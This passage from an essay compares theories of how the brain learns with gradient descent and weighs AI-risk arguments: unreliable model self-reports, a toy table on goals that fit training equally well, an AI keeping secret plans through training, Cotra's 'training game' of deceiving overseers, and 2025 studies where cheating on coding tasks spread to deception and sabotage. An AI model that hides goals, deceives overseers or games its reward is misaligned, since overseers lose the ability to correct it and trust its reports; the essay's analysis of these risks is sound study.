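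Orthonormal concludes that training shapes a model's answers about itself towards a good final response, so people who ask a model to introspect tend to find whatever they were looking for. Orthonormal also suggests that human introspection may change the mind that does it, by repeatedly bringing distant patterns of thought together until they fit better. A model with fixed weights can't change itself that way during a conversation. A mind without slack might instead be more coherent and so give more reliable reports, but Orthonormal thinks published conversations don't seem to come from such a mind.

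Another reason to distrust these reports doesn't depend on slack. A language model that has only been pretrained generates text by predicting what comes next, so its "I feel afraid" is a prediction about human writing. Byrnes contrasts this with people, who in his view copy others because they want to. Sotala thinks the contrast is less sharp, because people often act out their expectations of what someone like them would do. For example, someone who stops seeing themselves as lazy and decides they lacked the right tools may start to behave differently. Even so, people learn to talk about their feelings while having them, whereas a language model learns from other people's words. Our intuitions about self-reports could therefore mislead us even if the brain ran exact backpropagation.

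### Goals that fit the training data equally well

Marks describes a case in which precise training wouldn't help. A model learns that its overseers have a thumbs-up button and that pressing it produces reward. Throughout training, the overseers press the button exactly when they are happy. The model could come to value either human happiness or button presses, and it would earn the same reward either way.

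A model with two weights shows what decides between them. Its score for an outcome is one weight times a signal that the human is happy, plus the other weight times a signal that someone pressed the button. In training, both signals are always on and the score should be 1. The test outcome, in which someone pressed the button but the human is unhappy, should score 0.

| Training | Weight on happiness | Weight on the button | Score in the test |
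|---|---|---|---|
| Both weights start at 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Happiness starts with a weight of 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| The button's signal is twice as strong | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Training also includes the test case | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The gradient is exact in all four rows. In the first three, learning stops when the training score is right, and the result depends on the starting weights and on how strongly the network represents each signal. Only new data removes this dependence. A different learning rule wouldn't help, because settling is identical to backpropagation in a network without hidden units, and trial and error from a single reward gives the same changes on average.

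This indifference to goals is also part of the evolution argument. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, another supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, illustrates it with squirrels that hoard nuts without knowing why hoarding helps them. This point doesn't depend on treating evolution as a form of training, so Pope's reply doesn't refute it.

In *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* (2023), Mikhail Samin argues that an AI could keep secret plans through training. A capable AI with almost any goal could see that it needed a high score to survive training, and would get one. Gradient descent would therefore improve its ability to score well without any pressure to change the goal. Samin expects gradient descent to achieve a low loss, but worries that the loss won't represent what people value.

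Optimists reply that the goal a network learns depends on which solutions are easier to learn, as well as on the data and the loss. Pope argues that networks favour shorter circuits, because a shorter circuit leaves more of the network free to vary. In a ten-layer network, a circuit that needs all ten layers fits in one position, while one that needs five consecutive layers fits in six. A model that does what its developers want needs fewer steps than one that recalls a hidden goal, works out that obedience serves that goal for now, and then obeys.

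Pope and Belrose also argue that human values can't be very complicated, because children learn them within a few years. They say an AI that learned morality first would want to help its developers keep it moral as it became more powerful. The second row of the table partly supports this, since a goal with a head start keeps its lead as long as the data don't distinguish it from the other goal. Samin thinks a head start won't last, because training may replace the network's early algorithms with more capable ones that could score well with many different goals. The table can't rule that out, because its two signals never change.

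A preference for simple solutions may not distinguish between the goals in Marks's example anyway, because "the human is happy" and "someone pressed the button" both seem simple for a model that understands the world well. Marks adds that many people become addicted to things, which looks like forming a desire to act directly on one's own reward circuitry. Addiction would be stronger evidence about AI if the brain approximated backpropagation, because human learning would then be more like a neural network's.

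The situation is worse if the wrong goal earns more reward. If human raters miss a certain kind of flaw, an answer that hides the flaw scores higher than one that admits it, and the exact gradient pushes the model towards hiding it. Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk, says a model is "playing the training game" when it does whatever scores best, including deceiving its overseers. She argues in an appendix published by Cold Takes that anyone who expects a powerful model not to do this is claiming to know a particular way in which gradient descent falls short of the best score. She would want researchers to predict such shortfalls correctly many times before relying on one. A crude learning rule might miss rewards for honesty as well as rewards for deception.

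The goals or character a model acquires can depend on more than the behaviour that training reinforces. In research reported in 2025, language models trained to write insecure code without warning the user also became misaligned on unrelated tasks. This broader misalignment didn't appear when the user in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a security class. The code was insecure in both cases, but the request changed what kind of assistant would write it.

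In November 2025, Anthropic reported a similar pattern in reinforcement learning. A model that learned to cheat on coding tasks also became more willing to deceive and sabotage in other situations. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting prevented most of this other misbehavior, although the model kept cheating.

Gradient descent worked as designed in these experiments and produced the behaviour that the loss or the reward favoured. Optimists can take some comfort from the results, because a small change in context had a large and fairly understandable effect. But the researchers found that effect by testing the finished models, and they could not have found it from the loss alone.

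The table sets these four claims against the three accounts of how the brain learns.

| Claim about AI | If the brain approximates backpropagation | If activity settles first | If the brain relies on coarse or short-range signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent would remove a secret plan | People's secret desires count against it, unless their reward circuits never penalised those desires | Nearly the same, because each neuron still gets its own error | People's secret desires say little about networks |
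| Developers can steer a model more precisely than parents can steer a child | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Slack in human minds makes our intuitions about self-reports misleading for language models | Loses most of its support, though learning from human text is a separate reason for caution | Loses most of its support if settling is nearly complete | Plausible, mainly for rare events and long chains of thought |
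| Exact gradients don't choose between goals that fit the data equally well | Unchanged, and human addiction becomes stronger evidence | Unchanged | Unchanged, but human addiction is weaker evidence |
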